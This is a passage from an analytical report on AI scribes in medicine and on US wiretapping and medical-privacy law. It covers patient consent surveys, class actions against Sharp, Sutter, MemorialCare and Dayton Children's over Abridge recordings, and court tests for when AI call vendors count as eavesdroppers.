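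Other refusal figures are too rough to confirm Kaiser's. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 79 of the 89 British general practitioners who routinely asked for consent estimated that no more than 10% of patients declined. That fits Kaiser's rate, but also a rate 20 times higher. Some other GPs did not ask. One compared the scribe to a Dictaphone, which she had also used without seeking consent, and another relied on notices on the doors and desks. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small palliative care pilot, two residents asked 21 patients and all agreed. Even if one patient in ten would normally refuse, 21 patients in a row would agree about one time in nine.

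Kaiser's figure is probably a fair estimate of how often a hospital will be unable to use the scribe because a patient refuses. Stanford's survey better shows how many patients would rather do without the scribe, because they had experienced it and could answer without their doctor watching.

### Visits with and without a scribe

Hospitals often argue that AI scribes benefit patients because the doctor can look at them instead of at a keyboard. Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026) tested this at Emory University in Atlanta in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*. They compared survey answers from 8,120 patients seen between February and April 2025 by providers who did or did not use a scribe. The survey covered six aspects of the visit, including the provider's communication, the provider's attention and the quality of the written summary.

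Only one of the six comparisons showed a difference. Patients whose provider used a scribe had 13% higher odds of being satisfied with the time the provider spent with them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 26%, so the true effect could be close to zero, and chance alone could fairly easily produce one such result in six comparisons. Providers who use a scribe may also differ from those who don't in ways that patients notice.

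Results were similar in emergency departments. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used AI, compared with 76.6% when the clinician did not. Patients whose clinician used AI were no more likely to recommend the department. Any benefit patients notice therefore seems small and mostly related to the clinician's attention.

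These comparisons are good evidence that scribes do not generally spoil visits, but weak evidence of consent, because a patient can enjoy the doctor's full attention and still object to a company keeping the audio.

### Patients whom nobody surveyed

Stanford surveyed only English speakers, and UC Davis sent its email only in English, but both hospitals may record patients who speak other languages. In the Stanford emergency visits that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, 369 of the 1,881 patients recorded by a scribe (19.6%) needed an interpreter. One UC Davis physician assumed that the scribe understood Pashto.

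*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that more than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English. In the study's simulated English and Spanish visits, the scribes repeated interpreters' mistakes in the notes. This gives patients who rely on an interpreter another reason to care about the scribe, and they also depend on the interpreter to explain what they are agreeing to.

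*Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations of AI scribes have looked mainly at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. A Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, included people who answered in Mandarin, Chinese dialects or Malay. Of its 39 patients, 24 (61.5%) would recommend the tool to other physicians, but only eight answered in a language other than English, which is too few to show whether their views differed.

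People without email could not answer the UC Davis survey and would have had trouble answering Stanford's. The surveys also left out relatives and friends who come to appointments. Stanford required clinicians to tell them about the recording but sent the survey only to the patient.

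## The lawsuits against Sharp, Sutter and MemorialCare, and American recording law

Jose Saucedo had an appointment in July 2025 at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, a large health system in San Diego. According to the lawsuit he filed that November, nobody told him that an AI scribe was recording it, and he found out only when he read the note in his medical record. The note also stated that he "consented" after someone "advised" him of the recording, but he says neither happened.

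In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, Saucedo alleges that Sharp had no consent process that complied with California law, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He alleges that Sharp never gave him the opportunity to object to the scribe, whereas the patients surveyed at Stanford and UC Davis knew about the scribe and could object to it.

So far only his account is public. According to Sisson in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sharp told a reporter that it could not comment on pending litigation but that "patient safety and privacy are our top priorities at all times."

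The scribe was Abridge, which Sharp had introduced three months before the appointment. Abridge (2025) announced in a press release that Sharp would use it throughout the organisation to produce "comprehensive, compliant, and billable documentation". Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients during the rollout, according to de Marco (2025) in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The lawyers want to represent everyone in California whom a Sharp provider recorded without consent from April 1, 2025 onwards. Their estimate does not show how many of those 100,000 patients were not asked for consent, and Sharp may not know either if the consent statements in the notes are unreliable.

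### The request for deletion

According to de Marco's account of the complaint, the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo contacted it. The clinic also told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, adds that the vendor allegedly could not delete the audio immediately on request. Sharp offered to remove or change the AI-generated note instead, according to the lawsuit as described in *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*.

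UC Davis Health and CPCMG also keep their Abridge recordings for 30 days, so the clinic was probably describing a standard setting rather than deciding on his request. Some patients in the New York study wanted to know whether they could withdraw their consent later. On Saucedo's account, even a patient who had never consented could not get the audio deleted early.

Changing the note would have corrected Saucedo's chart, but the audio would have stayed on the vendor's servers. The change might also have removed the only document from which he had learned of the recording. He is asking the court for damages, corrections to the medical records and an order that stops Sharp from using the tool without proper consent.

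### How a false record of consent could arise

Saucedo's lawyers allege that Abridge inserted the consent statement into charts automatically. If so, the note would read the same whether or not the doctor had asked for consent. More innocently, the doctor may have used a personal template containing the sentence, or may have asked so briefly that Saucedo did not notice. The alleged apology does not establish whether the doctor asked, because the clinic may have admitted making the recording without admitting that nobody asked him.

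Clinicians should catch a false consent statement as well as a wrong dose when they review the draft, wherever the statement came from. But a doctor looking for medical errors could easily miss a standard sentence that appears in every note.

The audio may not help settle whether Saucedo consented. A doctor who follows California's rule asks before starting the recording, so the patient's answer may not be recorded. Saucedo also sued about four months after the appointment, and by then the audio was probably gone unless Sharp or Abridge had kept a copy for the litigation. That leaves the chart note as the main written evidence of consent.

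An automatic statement of consent would not prove that anybody had asked the patient. It would also make a hospital's own checks useless, because an audit of the notes would find almost perfect compliance whether or not staff had asked. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to turn off default consent wording, require someone to confirm consent manually and keep the record of consent separate from the rest of the documentation.

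The allegation could also affect whether the case can proceed as a class action. Sharp could argue that the court would have to examine what each doctor said to each patient. Sharp would normally use the charts to show that its doctors had asked for consent, but if the software wrote the same sentence in every chart, the charts would prove very little about whether any particular patient was asked.

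### Whose permission American law requires

HIPAA does not require separate consent to record a visit for treatment. It lets health care providers use patient information for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient, and share it with a vendor under a business associate agreement.

When a company describes its scribe as HIPAA-compliant, it is describing how it protects patients' information, not claiming that patients have agreed to anything. Abridge calls its technology "100% HIPAA-compliant", as Sisson notes, and doctors repeat such assurances to patients who ask questions. The law firm Alston & Bird warns hospitals that HIPAA "is not a complete shield", because wiretapping and medical confidentiality laws may separately require consent.

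The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting conversations, but it exempts anyone who takes part in the conversation or has one participant's permission. A doctor who records a visit is a participant, so the doctor's own consent is normally enough under federal law. The exemption does not apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as fraud.

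Lawyers suing hospitals over patient data have tried to use this exception. In a case about data from an online patient portal, the privacy group EPIC argued in a brief to a federal appeals court that a health system loses the exemption when it discloses patients' information in violation of HIPAA. In March 2026, a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a suit that made a related argument against ZoomCare, a clinic company that used Google Analytics on its booking website. The patient had not alleged enough facts to show that the company should lose its exemption because of HIPAA violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026).

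The exception is harder to apply to an AI scribe. In *Sussman v. ABC* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the exception applies only if the person recording intends to use the recording for a crime or tort. It is not enough that making the recording broke another law. Most doctors who use a scribe just want help with the note, unlike the chiropractor in *US v. Hollern*, who used his recordings for sales coaching.

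Most states also require only one participant's consent. Anderson, Sinha, Cohen and Jones count 34 one-party states and 16 with all-party or mixed rules. Some states with mixed rules treat phone calls differently from in-person conversations. Oregon, for example, lets one participant record a phone call but generally requires that everyone in a face-to-face conversation know it is being recorded.

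A health system that operates in several states may need different consent procedures for the same product. The HIPAA Journal lists the Mayo Clinic among Abridge's users. Mayo has hospitals in Minnesota, where the doctor's consent is legally enough, and in Florida, where the patient must also agree.

### The claims against Sutter and MemorialCare

Three patients filed *Washington v. Sutter Health* in federal court in Northern California on April 8, 2026. Christina Washington and Dennis Gueretta had received care from Sutter Health, and Rebecca Matulic from MemorialCare, within the previous six months. They allege that clinicians used Abridge to record their appointments without clear notice or informed consent. Neither health system appears to have responded publicly.

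Potter Handy, the patients' law firm, sets out five claims in its *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). The complaint gives no dates for the visits, no doctors' names and no account of how the three patients learned of the recordings. Many of the allegations about how Abridge handles recordings are made "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe them but cannot yet prove them. The proposed class includes people whom the health systems recorded "despite declining consent", although none of the three plaintiffs claims to have declined.

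The most straightforward claim is under section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which prohibits intentionally recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any participant wants it kept among the participants. A medical appointment is an obvious example, so the dispute is likely to be about consent. Potter Handy alleges that the health systems had no standard procedure for obtaining consent, gave clinicians no required script and provided no reliable light or sound to show when they were recording. Those failings would make it more likely that some patients were recorded without consent, but they would not prove that these three patients' doctors failed to ask.

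California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) concerns disclosure rather than recording. The plaintiffs argue that sending the audio to Abridge disclosed their medical information, which required a written authorisation. That authorisation would have had to name the recipient, explain the purpose, describe the information, set an end date and tell patients that they could revoke it. On this argument, even a patient who agreed aloud to the use of the scribe would have a claim, because the authorisation had to be in writing.

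The complaint quotes the CMIA's ban on unauthorised disclosure but leaves out the exceptions, which weakens this argument. One exception lets providers share patient information with companies that process medical data or do other administrative work for them, and a scribe vendor seems to fit that description well. The exception would be a weaker defence if the vendor also used the recordings for its own purposes, such as improving its models, as the plaintiffs allege.

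The plaintiffs also seek $1,000 for each negligent release of medical information. The CMIA does not require them to prove harm, but they may have to prove that an unauthorised person saw the information. Sutter won an earlier case on this point, *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), after a thief stole a computer holding the records of about four million patients. A California appeals court ordered the case dismissed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone viewed the records. In the new complaint, Potter Handy alleges that people associated with Abridge "had the ability to access" the recordings, which may not be enough.

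The claim for intrusion upon seclusion requires an intentional intrusion into someone's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. An exam room is private. The defendants could point out that the recordings helped doctors write notes, and that nearly three quarters of patients in Stanford's survey wanted their provider to use the scribe again. But Stanford's rules required clinicians to tell patients about the recording, and the plaintiffs' main objection is that nobody told them.

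The federal Wiretap Act claim looks weakest. The doctors took part in the conversations, and the complaint does not address the one-party rule or allege that anyone made the recordings to commit a crime or tort. It describes the health systems' motives as "commercial and operational", including better documentation and billing, which makes a criminal purpose harder to argue. The proposed nationwide class depends on this claim, because the other four are limited to Californians.

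The fifth claim, under California's unfair competition law, relies largely on the same conduct. The plaintiffs say they would have gone elsewhere or asked for different conditions if they had known about the recording, and they want back part of what patients paid for their care.

Abridge is not a defendant, so the case may not settle whether a vendor is itself an eavesdropper. Alston & Bird points out that the plaintiffs allege the recording itself was a violation, not only the later uses of the data. They could therefore win under section 632 without the court deciding what a vendor may do with a recording that the patient agreed to. But they also ask the court to order the deletion of unlawfully obtained conversations, which would prevent their further use.

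### What counts as consent in California

Section 632 does not require written consent, so spoken consent before the recording starts should normally be enough. Clear notice may also be enough. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business does not violate the section if it tells everyone at the start of a phone call that it will record.

A hospital could argue that a patient who hears about the scribe and keeps talking has accepted it, like a caller who stays on the line after a recording announcement. But a patient who has waited weeks for an appointment may feel unable to leave, whereas a caller can hang up. A poster is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because the patient may not have seen it. Kaiser's use of handouts and posters in its pilot would be harder to defend if its doctors had not also asked for permission.

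The plaintiffs in the Sutter case want a stricter standard than section 632, which requires only consent. Potter Handy repeatedly refers to "prior, express, and informed consent". Alston & Bird notes that the complaint does not define what would make notice clear or a choice meaningful. A court that accepted the stricter standard would have to decide what patients need to know before their consent is valid.

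In Abridge's suggested wording, which Sisson reproduces, the doctor says that a tool will record the conversation to help write the note, explains that this leaves more attention for the patient, and asks, "Is that okay with you?" A patient who says yes has clearly agreed to a recording, but the script does not mention the company, its servers or how long it keeps the audio. Far fewer patients consented when given the longer description in the New York study, which included such details. If California law required doctors to disclose those details, many patients who had said yes to the short question would not have given valid consent.

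Patients may find little more information in their provider's privacy notice. The privacy policy that Sisson found on Sharp's website was dated April 14, 2003, 22 years before Sharp introduced the scribe.

The CMIA has stricter formal rules when it requires an authorisation. To be valid, the authorisation must be in writing, and Alston & Bird notes that the law prescribes the type size. A hospital that wanted to be safe under both laws could have patients sign a separate form naming the vendor and still ask for their consent aloud at each visit.

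Some hospitals already do something similar. After the Sharp lawsuit, Sisson asked other San Diego providers about their practices. UC San Diego Health, which uses a scribe called Nabla, said it requires written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the exam room at each visit. Rady Children's Hospital said clinicians in its pilot must get consent. Scripps Health would not say whether it used such a tool.

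Asking everyone in the room matters because section 632 protects every party to the conversation. A wife who describes her husband's symptoms is a party, and he cannot necessarily consent for her. Becker's Hospital Review summarises the rule as requiring the patient and clinician to agree, which is incomplete when a relative takes part. Kaiser says its staff also ask people accompanying the patient. Alston & Bird advises hospitals to check that spouses and caretakers clearly know about the recording and its purpose.

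Neither California lawsuit is likely to clarify the rights of relatives who are recorded during a patient's visit. The proposed class against Sutter and MemorialCare covers people who received medical care, and Saucedo's covers people who had a medical visit, so a recorded relative would have to sue separately.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that patients should be able to withdraw consent and that hospitals should ask for it separately from the other paperwork. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she told Sisson. Section 632 does not specify how long consent lasts. A patient who agreed at a routine check-up may feel differently at an appointment about depression or an abortion, so asking at each visit is safer for the hospital and fairer to the patient.

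### What missing consent could cost

CIPA allows damages of $5,000 per violation, or three times the patient's actual losses if that is more. Suppose a California health system records 40,000 visits and consent is missing in 0.5% of them. At $5,000 each, those 200 visits could lead to $1 million in damages, even if no patient lost any money.

Forgetting to ask for consent at only 0.5% of visits would be a good record, given how many of the British general practitioners surveyed did not routinely ask. Doctors in California have a stronger legal reason to ask, but if they forgot at one visit in ten, the same 40,000 recordings would expose the health system to $20 million in damages. For Sharp, $5,000 for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. That figure assumes one violation per patient and that no patient consented, so it is not a forecast.

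The plaintiffs in the Sutter case seek damages under several laws. The table applies the amounts in Potter Handy's complaint to the 200 visits in the example.

| Claim | Amount sought | For 200 visits |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA section 632 | $5,000 per violation | $1 million |
| CMIA, negligent release | $1,000 per release | $200,000 |
| CMIA, unauthorised disclosure | Up to $3,000 in punitive damages and $1,000 in legal fees, plus actual losses | Up to $800,000, plus actual losses |
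| Federal Wiretap Act | $10,000 per violation | $2 million |

A court would not necessarily add these amounts together, and the federal claim may well fail. But the CMIA figures could also be too low. If sending audio to a vendor requires written authorisation, spoken consent would not protect the hospital in the other 39,800 visits, and the total at $1,000 for each of the 40,000 visits would be $40 million. The written authorisation argument could therefore cost the hospital much more than the missed consent argument, although the exception for companies that process medical data makes it less likely to succeed.

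Such sums can affect hospitals even if no court awards them. Alston & Bird writes that plaintiffs have used the threat of statutory damages to obtain settlements over website tracking software, and that they are now using the same laws against AI scribes. A hospital sued for tens of millions of dollars might settle even if its doctors usually asked for consent, especially if it could not prove that they had.

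### The Pennsylvania lawsuit

Pennsylvania also requires the consent of everyone in a private conversation. In November, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* on a class action claiming that health care providers' use of AI violates the state's wiretapping law. The lawsuit concerns the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network, a group of 14 hospitals owned by Highmark Health in Pittsburgh.

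The network does not appear to have responded publicly. Before the lawsuit, James Solava, one of its primary care physicians, told CBS News that doctors open the app on their phones and the patient consents to its use. At the time, 400 of the network's clinicians were using the app. His account is evidence of how doctors were supposed to use the tool, but not of whether a particular doctor asked a particular patient for consent.

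Highmark Health also owns an insurance business. A press release from Abridge (2025) announced that the two companies would work on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. They hope to complete it in real time during the visit. Many patients would welcome a quicker answer, but someone who had agreed to be recorded only to help the doctor with the notes might not expect the conversation to inform an insurer's decision, and might describe their symptoms differently if they knew.

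Pennsylvania's statutory damages are lower than California's. The minimum is $100 for each day of the violation or $1,000, whichever is higher, so 200 recordings without consent would cost at least $200,000.

None of the three lawsuits appears to have a reported ruling on the merits yet. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the Sharp case as still open in April 2026. A Pennsylvania ruling from that February suggests that a judge might first want details of the interactions at issue. In *Muraski v. Penn Highlands Healthcare*, two people claimed that a health system had used tracking software to collect data about their visits to its website. A federal court dismissed their claim under the state's wiretapping law because they had not given the "specifics" of what they did on the site, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania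 Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026). Without those details, the court considered the case closer to a "law-school hypothetical" than a real dispute.

The California courts do not have to follow that decision, and recording someone in an exam room is different from tracking a website visitor. But if the courts also require specifics, Saucedo has a stronger position than the patients suing Sutter and MemorialCare because he can identify the clinic, the month of the appointment and the sentence in his chart that he says is false.

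## The pizza-order case: when the software company counts as an eavesdropper

The patients suing Sutter and MemorialCare did not sue Abridge, the company that supplied the scribe. By contrast, when Eliza Taylor sued over a pizza order, she sued only the software company, not the restaurant.

Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card details, believing nobody else was on the line. According to her complaint, the voice belonged to ConverseNow, which had redirected the call to its own servers. ConverseNow's AI assistants take phone orders for more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states. The company said on its website that its "millions of live conversations each month" improved its system, and its privacy policy allowed it to use the information to improve its products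 and advertisements.

Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Under her ruling, a company that handles calls for a business can count as an eavesdropper on them, depending on what it is able to do with the recordings. The ruling does not establish that ConverseNow broke the law, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

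### A second listener or a tape recorder

Taylor's main claim was under section 631 of CIPA. That section prohibits tapping a telephone line, reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties, using information obtained in either way, and helping someone else do any of these things. The hospital lawsuits rely instead on section 632, which covers recording.

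California courts exempt the parties to a conversation from section 631. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the defendant taped a phone call with the plaintiff and later played the tape to other people. The court rejected the claim because people on a call know the other party is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the defendant secretly listened to a call between the plaintiff and his ex-wife, at her request. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate the law. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, and said the auditor could be a machine.

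Domino's could therefore tape its own calls without violating section 631, although section 632 might still require the caller's consent. ConverseNow argued that it was just a tool Domino's used, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Taylor argued that ConverseNow was a second listener, like the defendant in *Ribas*.

### The extension test and the capability test

Judges have mostly used two tests to decide between these arguments. Under the extension test, a vendor is an extension of the business that hired it unless it uses the data for its own purposes. The leading case is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which FullStory, a software vendor, recorded visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling on Noom's website. FullStory kept the data on its own servers, but the plaintiffs did not allege that it used the data for its own purposes, so the court treated FullStory as a tool that Noom used, like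 a tape recorder.

Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. This test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which involved similar software from the vendor ActiveProspect.

Illston chose the capability test. Taylor would probably also have satisfied the extension test, because she alleged that ConverseNow actually used the calls to improve its product. She still had to allege that the company intentionally intercepted her call while it was in progress. Illston found that she had, because ConverseNow's assistant answered live and the company had tailored its system to Domino's phones.

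Allegations about reuse can affect whether a software company counts as a third party, as in *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a case about Kaiser Permanente's online chat. In 2023, the court found that the complaint did not show Salesforce could use the chats for anything except relaying them to Kaiser. The plaintiff then added details of how Salesforce used such conversations to train its AI models and develop products. In 2024, the court held that Salesforce was a third party.

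### Google's call-centre software

The choice of test mattered more in *Ambriz v. Google*. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* lists Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot among the businesses whose call centres used the Google software at issue. The software could talk to callers itself, or transcribe a call and suggest replies to a human agent.

Misael Ambriz first sued over a call to Verizon. The court dismissed that complaint because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents, according to FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not*. Other callers joined the case, and in February 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed an amended complaint to proceed.

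Google compared its product to a tape recorder. According to the law firm Goodwin, Google also argued that it had not trained its models on the calls and could do so only with its business customers' permission. Lin held that Google's ability to use the calls was enough. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), the evidence of that ability was Google's own terms, which let it use the data if the business customer agreed.

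Google would have had a much better chance under the extension test. Its terms also allowed Home Depot to let Google learn from a customer's call without giving the customer any say.

### The arguments for each test

The extension test has the advantage of judging a company by what it did. Section 631 is a criminal law, and it seems harsh to call a company a wiretapper for something it could do but hasn't done. In a decision about website tracking, described by the National Law Review, a federal judge warned against assuming that California's legislature meant to make companies criminally liable for using third-party software. Under *Rogers*, a business can record its own calls without violating section 631. If the business rents the recorder from a company that does nothing else with the calls, the caller is arguably no worse off.

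This test fits poorly with the wording of the law. As the *Javier* court pointed out, section 631 already has a separate clause about using intercepted information. That clause would add almost nothing if a vendor had to use the information before it could count as an eavesdropper. The test is also hard for callers to meet, because most of the evidence of what a vendor does with its recordings is inside the company. Taylor could quote ConverseNow's website, but a caller whose vendor said nothing publicly about reuse might have no way to start a case.

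The capability test avoids both problems and fits *Ribas* better. In that case, the California Supreme Court treated a third person's listening as the harm, so it did not ask what the listener planned to do with the conversation.

The capability test is weak because "capability" can be read very broadly. A company that stores calls on its own servers can usually find a technical way to reuse them, even if its contract forbids this. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a case about calls to Capital One, the court noted a lack of evidence that Amazon's software was incapable of using the data for another purpose. A vendor would find it hard to prove that its software can't do this, particularly before the two sides have exchanged evidence.

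The law does not mention capability either. If the listener's plans were irrelevant in *Ribas*, it is unclear why a vendor's ability to reuse a call should matter. Some courts ask only whether the vendor is a separate company, which is arguably closer to *Ribas* but would make nearly every outside vendor a potential eavesdropper. Illston found that approach less helpful. The capability test is probably best understood as a compromise that protects vendors that cannot reuse a conversation and leaves those that have kept the right to reuse it open to liability.

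More judges have been adopting it. In November 2025 a federal court in San Diego used it in *Valencia v. Invoca*, another case about software that analyses customer calls (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

### The dental clinic's phone calls

A similar case under federal law had the opposite outcome. Megan Lisota, a patient of Tru Family Dental, phoned the clinic several times over two years about appointments. Heartland Dental, which did administrative work for the clinic, used a RingCentral phone system that transcribed and summarised calls and analysed callers' tone of voice. Lisota said she never knew about this or agreed to it. She sued Heartland and RingCentral under the federal Wiretap Act, but made no claim under state law.

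Lindsay Jenkins, a federal judge in Illinois, dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* in January 2026. She accepted that secret listening was the kind of injury a person can sue over. But the Wiretap Act exempts equipment that a communication service uses "in the ordinary course of its business". RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", so she found that listening to calls and analysing them was part of the service.

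Lisota objected that RingCentral also used the calls to refine its algorithms for other customers. Jenkins held that this training was at least "incidental" to the phone service because it helped maintain and improve the service. She contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising. She did not decide whether the consent of someone on the call also protected the companies, partly because it was unclear whether the clinic or Heartland had answered.

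The January ruling allowed Lisota to file an amended complaint, and she did. Jenkins dismissed the amended complaint on July 24, this time permanently, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. The exception again protected RingCentral and, by extension, Heartland, as the passage quoted in Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* shows. There appears to be no report of an appeal.

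Learning from customers' calls therefore helped make ConverseNow a third party under California law, but it did not remove RingCentral's protection under federal law. Farley and Saladrigas expect this difference to push future lawsuits towards states with wiretapping laws like California's.

An AI scribe vendor might not be able to use RingCentral's defence. The exception covers providers of communication services. Lisota did not dispute that RingCentral was one, but a scribe that listens in an exam room does not carry anyone's calls. Under federal law, though, the doctor's own consent would usually protect the vendor.

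### Appeals and changes to the law

No appellate court appears to have chosen between the extension and capability tests as of December 2026. But meeting the capability test may not be enough to win. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a case about the shoe company's website chat, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse. The evidence showed at most that the chat vendor could read customers' messages, not that it had read them in transit, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

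This does not contradict the capability test, which determines only whether a vendor counts as a third party. The plaintiff must still prove that the third party read a message in transit or tried to. In *Torres v Prudential Financial Inc* (2025), which involved ActiveProspect, the vendor in *Javier*, the court ruled for the defendants because the plaintiffs lacked evidence that ActiveProspect had read, or tried to read, their answers to an insurance form in transit. A vendor that transcribes speech during a call may find this defence harder to use, since live transcription looks much more like learning the contents of a conversation.

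In 2025, the Ninth Circuit also confirmed in a case against the pizza chain Papa John's that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. ConverseNow had made a similar argument, claiming it was a party because its assistant took the call. Illston rejected that claim because callers thought they were talking to Domino's.

Plaintiffs in federal court must also show concrete harm, which can be difficult if they rely on what a company could have done. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other Google services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI actually accessed. They have since amended their complaint, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026).

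A California bill, SB 690, would originally have exempted recording and interception for any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA, and the state Senate passed it 35–0. Its definition of that phrase came from California's consumer privacy law, which counts developing technology and improving a company's own service as business purposes. The bill might therefore have protected many vendors that train models on customers' calls, whichever test a court applied.

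The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its *SB 690* (2026) analysis that such a broad exemption could shield serious invasions of privacy, and called section 631 "a key protection". The bill's author agreed to limit the bill to a different part of CIPA, which covers devices that log phone numbers and similar routing data. Lawyers had been using that part to sue businesses over ordinary website tracking. The governor signed the narrower bill in September 2026 and urged legislators to restrict more website tracking claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. The law firm Jones Day notes that the bill does not amend section 631 or 632.

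### Two contracts for the same scribe

Suppose a patient in California has a phone appointment, and an AI scribe transcribes the call live on the vendor's servers without anyone telling the patient. Section 631 fits a phone call better than an in-person visit, because its clause about learning the contents of a communication covers messages in transit, and a conversation in an exam room isn't transmitted.

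One hospital's contract lets the vendor use the call only to write the note, while another's also lets the vendor use it to improve its products. The table shows how each test would probably classify the vendor under each contract.

| Contract | What the vendor does | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids reuse | Only writes the note | Tool of the hospital | Probably a tool of the hospital |
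| Forbids reuse | Trains its models anyway | Third party | Third party |
| Allows reuse | Only writes the note | Tool of the hospital | Third party |
| Allows reuse | Trains its models | Third party | Third party |

The tests clearly disagree only when the contract allows reuse but the vendor hasn't reused anything. Under the capability test, the permission alone could make the vendor an eavesdropper from the first call, even though the patient's experience would be the same if the contract forbade reuse. The patient is unlikely to have seen the contract in either case.

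The first row is marked "probably" because it is unclear whether capability means a contractual right to reuse the call or the technical ability to do so. The vendor has no right to reuse it under the contract, but a court that looked at the technology might find that it could. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies either to forbid reuse by contract and also disable it, or to announce that a third party operates the AI, and warns that some courts may require both. A contract like Google's, which allows reuse only if the customer agrees, would be risky under *Ambriz* even if the hospital had never agreed.

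As a party to the call, the hospital cannot eavesdrop on it, but it could still be liable under section 631, which also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper. At CIPA's $5,000 per violation, 1,000 calls under the contract that allows reuse could cost $5 million. Forbidding reuse would reduce that risk, but section 632 would still require asking patients for consent.

If the patient knowingly agrees to let the vendor listen, neither test matters. But agreeing to a recording may not be enough. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, which Bleicher and Landis describe, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call would be recorded. She argues that the notice did not disclose that an AI company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. If the court agrees, a doctor who asks only "Is it okay if I record this?" might not have obtained consent to the vendor's role.

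*Taylor* also leaves open whether a vendor counts as an eavesdropper if it may reuse only de-identified transcripts. The vendor could argue that it has no right to use anything that identifies the patient. The patient could reply that removing a name from the transcript afterwards does not change who listened to the call.

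## Dayton Children's Hospital and the use of recordings to train AI

A mother has sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that clinicians used the AI recording tool Abridge to record her children's medical visits without the family's knowledge. The federal complaint, which identifies her only as Jane Doe, alleges that nobody told the family about the tool "before or during the visit", according to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (November 27, 2026).

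Doe also alleges in her complaint that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, as Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. Her two children had received care that included mental health services, and the family had also used the emergency room. In the complaint, she describes families' "most private disclosures" becoming "raw materials" for AI. She seeks damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool.

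The hospital told Van Alstin, "we strongly dispute the allegations in this lawsuit." It would not discuss the details, but described the technology it uses as secure and HIPAA-compliant. That could be true even if Abridge trained its models on the children's visits, because HIPAA allows some reuse of patients' data without their permission.

### What is known about the lawsuit

According to the complaint, the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics as of May 2025. A local television report from around that time, which Van Alstin cites, put the share of providers using it at about 25%. Both could be right if every clinic had access to the tool but most clinicians had not started using it. The hospital's adoption of Abridge does not show whether a clinician recorded a particular visit, but the hospital's usage logs probably would.

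In its May 2025 announcement, Dayton Children's promised "more clinically useful and billable notes" and said Abridge had a robust privacy policy. The announcement does not mention asking families for permission, but press releases rarely describe consent procedures, so the omission is weak evidence about what happened in the exam room.

A judge has probably not approved the case as a class action, although Van Alstin writes that it "has been awarded class-action status". A plaintiff can call a lawsuit a class action when filing it, but a federal judge decides later, often after months of evidence and argument, whether it can proceed on behalf of a class. There is no sign of such a decision here, and WHIO reports only that someone filed a class action.

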